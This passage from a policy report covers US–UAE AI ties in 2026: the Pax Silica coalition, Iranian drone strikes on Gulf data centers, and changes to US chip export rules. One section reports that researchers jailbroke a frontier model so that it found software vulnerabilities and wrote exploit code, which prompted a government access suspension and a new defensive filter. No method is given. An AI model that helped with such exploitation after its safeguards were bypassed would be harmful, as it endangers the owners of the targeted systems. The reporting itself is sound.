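- **An economic security zone** in Kazakhstan is to protect mineral supplies.

PaxPass could become useful to the UAE, a major shipping hub. The State Department told applicants to plan for a second phase that includes other signatories. Bean names India and Indonesia as candidates but does not mention the UAE. Indonesia has not signed the Declaration, so even this benefit may not be limited to members.

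### What the statement on AI opportunity says about regulation

Thirty-five governments, including the UAE, signed the summit's other text. Helberg summarized it by saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". MLex describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

The wording of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is milder than either summary. The signatories "support the adoption of policies and frameworks" that advance innovation and promote investment, and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test, deploy and expand "secure and trusted" AI. The text includes no call to repeal laws or limit new ones. A government with strict rules could sign it and argue that its rules promote investment by making people trust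 AI. Still, the emphasis is clearly on growth, since the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear.

The UAE gave up nothing by signing. Its president had already set a two-year target of running half of federal government operations on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

The signatories will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. This could be more valuable to Abu Dhabi, because joint exports would let a company like G42 sell AI abroad alongside American firms. But the Atlantic Council points out that non-US companies appear to be ineligible for the consortia in the Commerce Department's AI export program. In February the White House announced a separate initiative to bring partner countries' companies into the American stack, but the department's March guidance for the export program did not mention it.

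### The order that cut off foreign users

The US government was restricting the newest American models while Helberg was warning against restriction. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected organizations that defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company published its objections the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

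The government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

The restrictions ended in stages:

| Date | What happened |
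|---|---|
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals; Anthropic disables both models for all users |
| June 17 | G7 leaders discuss a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced American models |
| June 25 | The Pax Silica summit opens with both models still unavailable |
| June 26 | The department lets a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls |
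| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models for testing. It was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for foreign partners when the controls ended. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the administration's caution extended to OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

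The order made no exception for members of Pax Silica. It treated users from the UAE, Japan and Britain the same as users from China. The UAE's investment in Anthropic did not exempt its users either. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed Mythos 5 to return for "certain trusted partners", he meant American companies and agencies, although the State Department uses nearly the same term for members of Pax Silica. The G7 discussion reported in techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) suggests that allied governments did not consider their access secure. Five of the G7 countries had signed the Declaration or were about to, but the UAE is not in the G7.

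The State Department told The National that promoting American technology and protecting it "are not mutually exclusive". Helberg did not answer the newspaper's questions about Anthropic, but he said the careful release of advanced models was meant to keep "friends and partners around the world" from coming under attack.

This defense has some merit. A model that helps criminals break into computers could harm Abu Dhabi as easily as Washington. Americans lost access too, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. The Declaration also supports protecting sensitive technology, so the order did not contradict it.

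But it showed that a partner can't rely much on the sentence about access to the "full stack". Chips already installed in Abu Dhabi keep working if the US government refuses the next license, but a developer can switch off a model within hours. Hosting the model in the UAE would not have helped, because the order applied to foreign users wherever they were. The UAE government wants AI agents to handle half its operations, so it has good reason to keep a second supplier.

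### An unfocused, American-centered coalition?

By the summer, critics were calling Pax Silica unfocused, too centered on the United States and inconsistent in its choice of members. Bean, who defends the initiative, summarizes these complaints and gives the absence of Canada and Mexico as an example of the inconsistency.

The charge that Pax Silica lacks focus is partly fair. In five months Helberg had attached its name to customs software, a university curriculum and a fund for mines and factories. He answered in March that the group had "minimal bureaucracy" and was "entirely around outcomes and projects". That answer is less persuasive because Bean found few tangible outcomes after the June summit and noted that no clear public-private partnerships had yet emerged.

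The better defense is that AI depends on all of these things at once. The Atlantic Council argues that earlier American initiatives dealt with minerals, chips and networks separately, so the same country could be a preferred partner in one area and second-best in another. The United States courted the UAE for its capital, for example, but placed it in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule. A single group makes such contradictions harder to ignore, although it did not prevent the June order.

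Bean sees the United States' central position as an advantage. He calls the structure "hub-and-spoke", with separate agreements that let Washington draw on what each partner does best. Helberg cited the UAE and Israel as evidence that the partners benefit too. According to Jewish Insider, he told the Financial Times that both had built up their technology sectors with American products and "punch far above their weight". The UAE is a convenient example because the advanced chips it most wants come from the United States. The structure is less attractive to a member that also wants to sell technology, which is one of G42's ambitions.

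The choice of members is the hardest to defend by Helberg's own standard of a "coalition of capabilities". That standard explains why Panama belongs, for its canal, and Kazakhstan, for its minerals. It doesn't explain why Canada, which also has minerals, and Mexico, which assembles many of the servers that American data centers use, are not members. Politics explains the list better than capabilities do, especially since Helberg had said that members must be aligned with the United States.

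Bean supports Pax Silica despite these complaints because no country, including the United States, can secure the whole supply chain alone. He warned that the coalition would weaken if partners saw no clear benefits. As evidence that it would last, he wanted to see investment announcements, mineral purchase agreements, construction or congressional funding by its first anniversary in December 2026.

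## The Iran war and the safety of data centers in the UAE

Construction in the UAE had to continue through a war. On February 28, 2026, 45 days after the ceremony in Abu Dhabi, the United States began Operation Epic Fury, a campaign of air and missile strikes on Iran launched with Israel. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against neighbors that host American forces, and its missiles and drones reached the UAE the same day. The UAE faced more of them than any other country and had counted 15 deaths by May 10. A ceasefire began on April 8 but did not fully hold.

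The war exposed a gap in the case for Pax Silica, which treats the Gulf as a secure place for compute. In the Declaration, security mostly means keeping the wrong governments from influencing or controlling technology, and the American conditions on chip sales mainly address theft and misuse. Neither protects data centers from drone attacks. As Kahn (2026) wrote in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, a data center has an address, and "that address can be hit by a drone". Data centers are easy targets because they are large, cannot move, and stop working without power or cooling even if the chips are intact.

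### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, divides its UAE region into three "availability zones". Each zone has its own data centers and power supply, so that a fire or flood in one should leave the other two running.

At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, objects hit an AWS data center in one zone, "creating sparks and fire", according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. A second zone then developed power problems, and about 60 AWS services went down. AWS took nearly 36 hours to confirm that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had landed close to a site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS said the strikes damaged structures, cut power and, in some places, led to water damage from putting out the fires, according to The Stack.

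Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

On March 3, AWS warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On September 15, the company announced that it could not restore anything stored only in the first zone, so customers with no copy elsewhere had lost their data permanently. AWS was still trying to recover resources in the other damaged zones and promised an update on replacing its infrastructure "in the coming months".

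The damage in Bahrain was worse. AWS told customers that it covered several zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services can withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). In March, AWS had reported damage to only one facility in Bahrain, so either the first strike did more harm than AWS realized or later strikes added to the damage.

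The IRGC also said on April 2 that it had targeted an Oracle data center in Dubai. An Oracle building in the city suffered minor damage around then, but it is unclear whether the building held any servers. Drones hit telecoms buildings in Fujairah and Sharjah in the same week.

### Energy, ports and shipping

Most of the damage in the UAE was to older industries. In March a drone started a fire at the Ruwais industrial complex, and the state oil company ADNOC shut a refinery there that can process 922,000 barrels a day. Fires also broke out at Dubai's Jebel Ali port and at Fujairah, where some oil loading stopped. The operator of an aluminum plant near Abu Dhabi expected repairs to take up to a year.

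The attacks on the Habshan gas complex matter most for compute because gas generates much of the UAE's electricity. Operators closed the site temporarily in March, and falling debris from an interception killed a worker there in April.

The UAE probably still suffered relatively little damage for the number of missiles and drones it faced. *Middle East War* (Lacsina, 2026) reported in November that the insurer Allianz Trade estimated the war had caused more than $200 billion in physical damage across the Gulf. But most of the 80-odd energy facilities on Allianz Trade's list were in Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain.

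### The drone strike at Barakah

On May 17, during the ceasefire, three drones crossed the UAE's western border. Air defenses shot down two, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern after drone strike close to Barakah nuclear power plant*. The third hit an electrical generator at the Barakah nuclear plant, outside the inner security perimeter. It was the first attack on the plant during the war, as PBS's *Drone attack starts fire at UAE nuclear power plant* (2026) noted.

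Nobody was hurt, and radiation levels stayed normal. But one of the four reactors, Unit 3, lost outside power. A reactor needs electricity for its cooling pumps even after it shuts down, and Unit 3 relied on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026) describes this as the first known case of a military attack cutting off outside power to an operating commercial reactor.

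The Emirati nuclear regulator had announced that all units were "operating as normal". Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, called the strike a "serious compromise of nuclear safety", according to AFP's *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety"* (2026). Grossi's description is much more accurate, given the day spent on emergency power.

The UAE blamed pro-Iranian militants in Iraq, though nobody has independently verified who launched the drones. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Condemns Terrorist Targeting of Barakah Plant Perimeter* (2026) called the incident an "unprovoked terrorist attack".

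The Barakah nuclear plant supplies about a quarter of the UAE's electricity, and nuclear power is one of the planned sources for the UAE–US AI campus. At full size, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of current Emirati demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). That is roughly Barakah's entire output. An attack on the power supply could therefore stop much of the campus even if no data center were hit.

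### Iran's threat against Stargate UAE

Iran has threatened the Stargate UAE campus by name. On April 3, IRGC brigadier general Ebrahim Zolfaghari released a video with satellite imagery of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight", according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the video threatened "complete and utter annihilation".

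Iran threatened to attack Stargate if the United States bombed Iranian power plants, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). The ceasefire began five days after the video, and no attack on the campus is publicly known. Shortly before the threat, the IRGC had named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets" without any such condition. Four of them, G42, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco, are partners in Stargate UAE.

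Small Wars Journal argued that the attacks on Amazon made the threat more than rhetoric. The campus's location is another reason to take the threat seriously. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked.

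### What can protect a data center?

The UAE's air defenses stopped most missiles and drones, but drones are hard to stop completely. Aletihad reported that, by one count in March, the country had detected 253 ballistic missiles, two of which landed on its territory, and 1,440 drones, 81 of which did. The defenses stopped about 94 percent of the drones (1,359 ÷ 1,440).

With a 94 percent interception rate, the chance of stopping all 12 drones in an attack on a single site is only about 50 percent (0.944¹²), assuming each drone has the same independent chance of getting through. This is a rough estimate. Some of the 81 drones presumably hit nothing important, and a site with its own interceptors should do better than the national average. But interceptions can also cause damage, as the falling debris at Habshan did.

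Spare sites protect data better than they protect compute. Most AWS customers resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Their backups had to be far enough away, since one attack can hit several zones at once. A company can copy its files to Europe cheaply, but to replace a gigawatt of chips, it must either pay for a second set of machines to stand idle or find free capacity elsewhere after an attack.

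**Dispersal** means building several smaller data centers instead of one campus, so that a single strike destroys less. Each site needs its own guards, air defenses and power connection. Training one large model across several sites is also harder, because the chips must constantly exchange results over long distances. Dispersal also does little to protect against an attack on the grid the sites share.

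Emirati officials are also considering underground sites, and might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Rock would stop a drone, but the data centers would still need to bring in electricity and release heat, so some equipment would remain exposed. The mountains are in Ras Al Khaimah and in Fujairah, whose oil port Iran repeatedly attacked.

**Backup generators** can power a site through a day like Unit 3's, but hardly through months of repairs to a damaged power station. They burn roughly a quarter of a liter of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so running 200 megawatts for a day would take about 1.2 million liters, and running the whole five-gigawatt campus would take 30 million.

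Insurance can pay for a new building and sometimes for lost income, but it cannot recover data or quickly supply replacement chips. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover for it. It is unclear how much the war has raised the price of that cover for Emirati data centers.

### Construction at the campus

State-backed companies took measures to protect workers at the height of the war and kept building through it, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

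Reuters reported on September 11 that the UAE was quietly revising its plan for the later phases, based on six people familiar with the matter. Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. The redesign includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling systems. Stargate UAE, the $30 billion first phase, would stay where it is, with some added protection against air attack.

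G42 did not deny the changes in its reply to Reuters, saying that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review. OpenAI said it was making good progress. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and timing. Dispersal and underground construction would almost certainly make the project more expensive.

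The first 200 megawatts were still due in 2026. On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) described them as "expected", and on November 17, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) described them as "supposed to be live this year". Both are minor outlets, and neither reported that anything had started.

As of mid-November, no capacity was confirmed to be running. The plan calls for 200 megawatts by the end of the year, 1,000 for Stargate UAE and 5,000 for the whole project. Even if the first 200 arrive on time, they will be 4 percent of the total and less than half of the 500 megawatts the UAE Embassy had advertised for 2026.

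Investors have not abandoned the region. AWS said it remained committed to its customers in Bahrain and the UAE and was replacing what it had lost. Humain, the Saudi AI company, was seeking an initial $2.5 billion for data centers in September. But the war could reduce what the Gulf states can spend. Allianz Trade projects that it will cost their economies a cumulative $790 billion by 2030. In April the UAE, which had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, held initial talks with the US government about financial support in case the war continued to strain its economy.

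### Had the fighting resumed by November?

The UAE had a calmer summer after Barakah, with no Iranian missiles aimed at it until August. It then reported a missile attack directed at its ships and suspended all trade and financial dealings with Iran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE Halts All Trade, Financial Dealings with Iran after Attack* (2026). Hostilities had resumed by November, although the known attacks on Emirati targets that month were at sea.

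On November 10 ADNOC's shipping company reported damage to one of its vessels in Emirati waters. Six days later Iranian drones attacked Bahrain, prompting the first emergency alert in months, according to *Iran attacks Bahrain in 'blatant challenge' to peace push* (Stickings, 2026). *Live updates* (Vasundharadevi, Hilotin and Borbon, 2026) reported that by November 18 Iran had attacked Bahrain again, another ADNOC vessel had been hit in the Strait of Hormuz, and American forces had struck the Iranian island of Qeshm.

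There was still no peace agreement in early December. The US military said that on December 3 it destroyed an Iranian sea drone that was trying to lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz, the second in a week (Pavithran, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *US destroys another Iranian sea drone in Hormuz, CENTCOM says*). The next day Pakistan renewed its offer to host talks.

### Too exposed, or closer to Washington?

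One reading of the war is that the Gulf is too dangerous for critical compute. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had long sold themselves as safe havens. Before the war, critics of the chip deal worried mostly about smuggling and about what a future government in Abu Dhabi might do, but Iran turned out to be the more immediate danger.

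The partnership with the US that gets the UAE its chips also makes the data centers that house them more attractive targets. Iran said it attacked Amazon for helping the US military, and it threatened Stargate to deter Washington.

The other interpretation is that the war bound the UAE more closely to the United States. The UAE's air defenses included American-made Patriot and THAAD systems, and by December the US military said it had protected more than 4,000 commercial vessels passing through the strait. When the UAE cut off trade with Iran, it also removed the grounds for the tariff Trump had threatened in January. The Commerce Department cited the war when it eased restrictions on chip exports to the UAE in July.

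Closer military ties do not determine which technology the UAE buys, though. Its air defenses also included South Korean, Israeli and Russian systems, and researchers spotted Chinese-made drones over Iran of a type that the UAE flies.

The first reading is right about critical computing. An American agency or AI company would be unwise to keep its only copy of a model, or the machines for an urgent military task, at a single site beside Al Dhafra. The reading is less convincing for ordinary commercial work. A company training a model can save its progress abroad and resume elsewhere if it can find the chips, and a chatbot's users can tolerate a slower connection to another region.

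The second reading better explains what the two governments did. Neither gave up on the campus, and the UAE responded to the danger by planning to spread the campus out and defend it. This plan will require more interceptors, and the UAE depends on the United States for many of those as well as for its chips.

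## The American export rule for the UAE, July 2026

The US Commerce Department eased its export controls on the UAE on July 10, 2026, a little over four months after the war began. Advanced AI chips still need an export license unless the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has approved the final recipient and every end user by name. G42 has that approval until April 6, 2027. Some press reports mistakenly treated the July change as the end of licensing for the country.

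The Federal Register published the full text, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, on July 14, four days after the rule took effect. BIS did not invite public comments first, and the law did not require it to.

### The UAE's status before July

BIS sorts countries into Country Groups, which determine how easily sellers can ship controlled goods to each country. A country can be in several groups at once. The UAE was in Group B, which let it receive some controlled goods under license exceptions. These exceptions let sellers ship without applying for a license if they meet certain conditions.

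But the UAE was also in D:3, for chemical and biological weapons concerns, and D:4, for missile technology. These listings removed some of the benefits of Group B. For example, BIS says a company could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone that falls under missile controls at an Emirati trade fair. Americans also faced limits on supporting Emirati rockets and drones with a range of 300 kilometers or more.

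The missile listing was also the reason the UAE needed licenses for AI chips. The chip controls that BIS enforces apply to countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless they are also in A:5 or A:6. (D:5 is the group of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.)

### The move to A:5

The July rule moved the UAE from D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which includes countries such as Britain, Australia, South Korea and India. That alone would have exempted the whole country from the chip license requirement, so BIS added provisions to keep the requirement.

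The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced a worldwide license requirement, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025 but did not repeal. BIS announced that it would enforce this requirement for the UAE on the most powerful chips, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). For less powerful AI chips, BIS wrote a new requirement that applies to the UAE by name. The UAE therefore joined A:5 without the chip access that normally comes with it.

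A seller can sell without the license only if the final recipient and all end users are on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations. The same list limits who in the UAE can use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a license exception and one of the main benefits of Country Group A:5. STA covers some military items, commercial satellites, and equipment for oil and gas, desalination and nuclear power.

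Other exceptions, such as the one for temporary exports, became more widely available. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects the press coverage by noting that the rule gives the UAE more access to license exceptions but does not remove the underlying license requirements.

BIS expects about 50 fewer license applications a year, which would save 25 hours of paperwork and $950. These figures are a poor guide to the value of the goods, since one application can cover tens of thousands of chips. Experts thought the change in chip access alone could be worth billions of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Jerusalem Post.

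### Who is on the list

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | No license needed | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license needed | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | No license needed | No | April 6, 2027 |
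| MGX | License needed, with a promise of favorable review | No | Not applicable |
| Everyone else | License needed | No | Not applicable |

The approval of government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or the government's contractors and grantees. ADNOC, the state oil company, therefore still needs a license for AI chips. The American companies' approval covers all their subsidiaries, but the list includes only two G42 companies besides the parent. G42's other subsidiaries may have to apply separately.

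MGX's treatment comes from one sentence in the rule's introduction, where BIS says it "intends to favorably review" applications for semiconductors and servers involving the fund. BIS gave no reason for singling out MGX. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the statement does not appear in the regulation itself, so each shipment still needs its own review.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. No addition was publicly known by early December.

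This procedure gives the Defense and Energy departments no stated role, although both normally help review export licenses. Yet a place on the list is worth much more than a license because it has no limit on quantity and, for most approved buyers, no end date.

The list could also affect Emirati investments in the United States. Foreign investors must notify CFIUS, the investment review committee, before certain deals with American companies that make sensitive technology. An investor eligible for STA is sometimes exempt. Morgan Lewis thinks only the Emirati government benefits for now, since G42 and Core42 cannot use STA. The exemption is much narrower than the fast track Al Hajeri described in January, and it comes from the export rule rather than the Pax Silica Declaration.

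### Must G42 become an American company?

BIS gave G42 and Core42 270 days. If they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply to stay on the list. (Morgan Lewis at one point gives the deadline as 270 days after April 6, evidently a slip.)

BIS did not define "US company". The phrase could mean a company that is legally registered in the United States, has its headquarters there, or has mostly American owners. Headquarters are a plausible test because BIS describes the eight American companies on the list as "U.S.-headquartered" and uses the same criterion to identify Chinese companies abroad. But Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American owners, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Journal's report.

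The list is worded more strictly than BIS's introduction. It does not mention becoming a US company, and the approval ends on April 6 "absent subsequent notice by BIS". Even if G42 did become one, it would be wise to get written confirmation before relying on its approval after that date.

On September 4, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and would not comment. By early December, with four months left, no sale or restructuring was publicly known.

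G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake. It is also expanding in the United States. In May, Core42 rented 20 megawatts of data-center capacity in Minneapolis, according to Bloomberg Government's *UAE's AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026). But renting space does not make Core42 American by any of the likely definitions.

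A majority sale would be a major concession by the UAE, because it would give foreign investors control of the company at the center of its AI program, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. An extension would be much easier for both governments, since BIS can grant one by giving notice. If neither happens by April 6, G42 can presumably keep the chips it has, because the license requirement covers exports and transfers, not possession, but it would need a license to buy more.

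G42 therefore has good reason to buy early, though electricity limits how many chips it can use. At 2 to 2.9 kilowatts per chip, the 200 megawatts planned for 2026 would power roughly 70,000 to 100,000 chips. That is two to three times the number BIS approved for G42 in November 2025.

### Four shipments under the rule

Suppose a seller wants to send 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to each of four buyers in the UAE in August 2026.

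The shipment to Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary needs no license if every end user is also on the list. Microsoft could also use STA to import thermal cameras to guard the building, an example BIS gives. If Microsoft took delivery of the machines for another company to use, the seller would have to check that company too.

**G42** can also receive its chips without a license in August. The same shipment would need a license on April 7, 2027, unless BIS extended the approval. In November 2025, BIS attached security and reporting conditions to G42's purchase. The July list sets no such conditions on new shipments, but G42's contract with Microsoft still requires security measures and customer checks.

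An Emirati bank that is not on the list needs a license, as it did before July. State ownership would not help, because the government's approval excludes state-owned corporations. The bank could ask BIS to add it to the list, but renting compute from Microsoft or Core42 would probably be simpler.

**The Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese company** also needs a license, but is much less likely to get one. Under a January rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS presumes that it will refuse such applications. The 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers still applies, and would apply even if the subsidiary were on the UAE list.

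BIS had to clarify this last requirement shortly before the UAE rule. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that the requirement still covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Alper (2026) reported for Reuters that the guidance was meant to close a possible loophole that may have let companies sell Nvidia's most advanced chips to these subsidiaries. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim blamed the administration for allowing the uncertainty.

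### Did joining Pax Silica earn the UAE easier exports?

Joining Pax Silica probably did not lead to the UAE's export rule, although the country had been a signatory for six months when the rule came out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) explains the change without mentioning Pax Silica. It cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American interests, including Operation Epic Fury, and bases the chip approvals on the AI framework of May 2025.

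The announcement also says the UAE reaffirmed its commitment to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, which the published framework does not mention. BIS did not give a ratio or amount.

In the rule, BIS gives further reasons, including the UAE's importance as a trading hub and its efforts to control sensitive exports. It does not list Pax Silica among them, although the State Department was promoting the coalition as a way to buy American AI and could have used the UAE's better export status to attract members.

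Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials also approached the White House directly after the war began, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Journal's report. They pointed to India, which gained better trade treatment after the United States named it a Major Defense Partner in 2016. The UAE, the only other country with that designation, received it in September 2024. India's better treatment came long before Pax Silica, which supports the defense explanation.

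Al Otaiba responded to the rule by emphasizing the defense designation and cooperation across six American administrations. G42 credited "years of constructive engagement" and called itself an authorized recipient "under the U.S.-UAE AI framework".

Qatar signed the Declaration two days before the UAE, but no similar rule for Qatar is publicly known. Israel signed a month earlier, in December 2025, and did not get the same upgrade. Just Security doubts that the United States can keep favoring the UAE over Israel and Saudi Arabia for long, and expects those two countries to ask for similar treatment. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template if other Gulf countries get an upgrade.

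Several signatories, including Britain, Australia, South Korea and India, have A:5 status, but they had it before Pax Silica existed. Signing the Declaration did not bring Qatar into A:5.

Membership may still have helped indirectly by giving the UAE an advocate in Washington. According to TNW, Helberg told Congress in February that the "common operating picture", G42's planned system for continuously monitoring its chips, was "unprecedented".

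But the main talks on chip access took place in the working group of the May 2025 partnership. The group met on March 26, and the State Department afterward promised "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The UAE already had that channel before it signed the Declaration.

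### Objections in Washington

Career staff at the Commerce Department had warned against the change. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* cites three former officials who knew of the warnings and two other people familiar with the matter.

In an August 5 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for any security analysis behind the decision. She pointed out that the UAE, unlike every other A:5 country, belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate export controls. These groups cover nuclear supplies, missile technology, chemical and biological weapons, and conventional arms and dual-use goods. The rule's own table supports this, marking the UAE under A:5 but under none of the four columns for those groups.

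BIS had already addressed some of this in the rule, calling the UAE a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and saying that an American export control officer there works with local authorities to stop diversion. This cooperation is useful, but it does not explain why the UAE should be the only A:5 country outside all four groups.

Some of the criticism is overstated. Warren's letter describes G42 as having license-free access to AI chips and "other sensitive U.S. technology", but G42's approval does not include STA. Two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, also wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, published by Kamlager-Dove's office (2026), describes D:3 and D:4 countries as subject to American arms embargoes, but the embargo group is D:5, and the United States was already selling weapons to the UAE.

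Their best question was what the UAE had changed in its conduct or its policy toward China to earn the upgrade. BIS's stated reasons mostly concern how useful the UAE is to the United States. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia, and argued that the United States had received little in return apart from the reported plan for G42 to become American.

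The critics also returned to the Emirati investment in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, whose stablecoin MGX had used. Warren said that Trump had made $263 million from the World Liberty deal (*Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified in July that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. According to the House letter, he did not say whether Lutnick had. At a February hearing, Helberg rejected the idea that the investment bought chips the UAE could not otherwise have had, arguing that the United States wants to export them. His answer fairly describes the administration's policy, but it does not explain the special promise to MGX.

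### Smuggled chips and rented chips

The administration's main response to concerns about chips being diverted to China is that the rules against Chinese buyers remain in force. Helberg said in February that, as far as he knew after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut its ties with China. In July, Al Zeyoudi, the Emirati trade minister, dismissed the idea that chip exports to the Gulf open a route to China.

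A license requirement lets officials examine a buyer before the chips are shipped. Without that review, they depend more on sellers' own checks and on investigators who catch violations afterward. On July 14, the day the UAE rule was published, Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that his enforcement resources were "spread too thin". BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad and wanted 65.

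Kessler also described the indictment of three people in a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. Guards at a campus in Abu Dhabi cannot prevent this kind of smuggling if the servers never reach the site. Approving a few large, visible buyers is somewhat less risky in this respect than opening the whole country.

Just Security argues that the United States had used conditions in export licenses to limit Chinese customers' rented remote access, but approved buyers no longer need those licenses. It also warns that the government now has less visibility and less legal authority to protect AI models stored in the Gulf from theft.

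One relevant but narrow restriction remained in July. According to Covington, exporters may need a license if they know, or have reason to know, that chips will be used to train AI models for a Chinese company and that those models will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The restriction would not cover a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial chatbot in Abu Dhabi.

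G42's monitoring system could help fill the gap. The State Department said in March that G42's Regulated Technology Environment, which includes audits and oversight, was already operating. G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. The July rule makes neither system a condition of G42's approval, so the United States would have to rely on G42's other agreements or threaten not to renew G42's place on the list.

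BIS moved to restrict rented access four months later, publishing an interim final rule on November 19. An agency can put such a rule into effect before it has finished taking comments. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions, according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described it as the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. The rule supports the critics' view that the earlier controls left a gap, although the gap was not unique to the UAE.

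The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. In July, BIS had used that rule's worldwide license requirement to keep control over the most powerful chips going to the UAE, so that control now needs a different legal basis.

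## The San Francisco Declaration, November 2026

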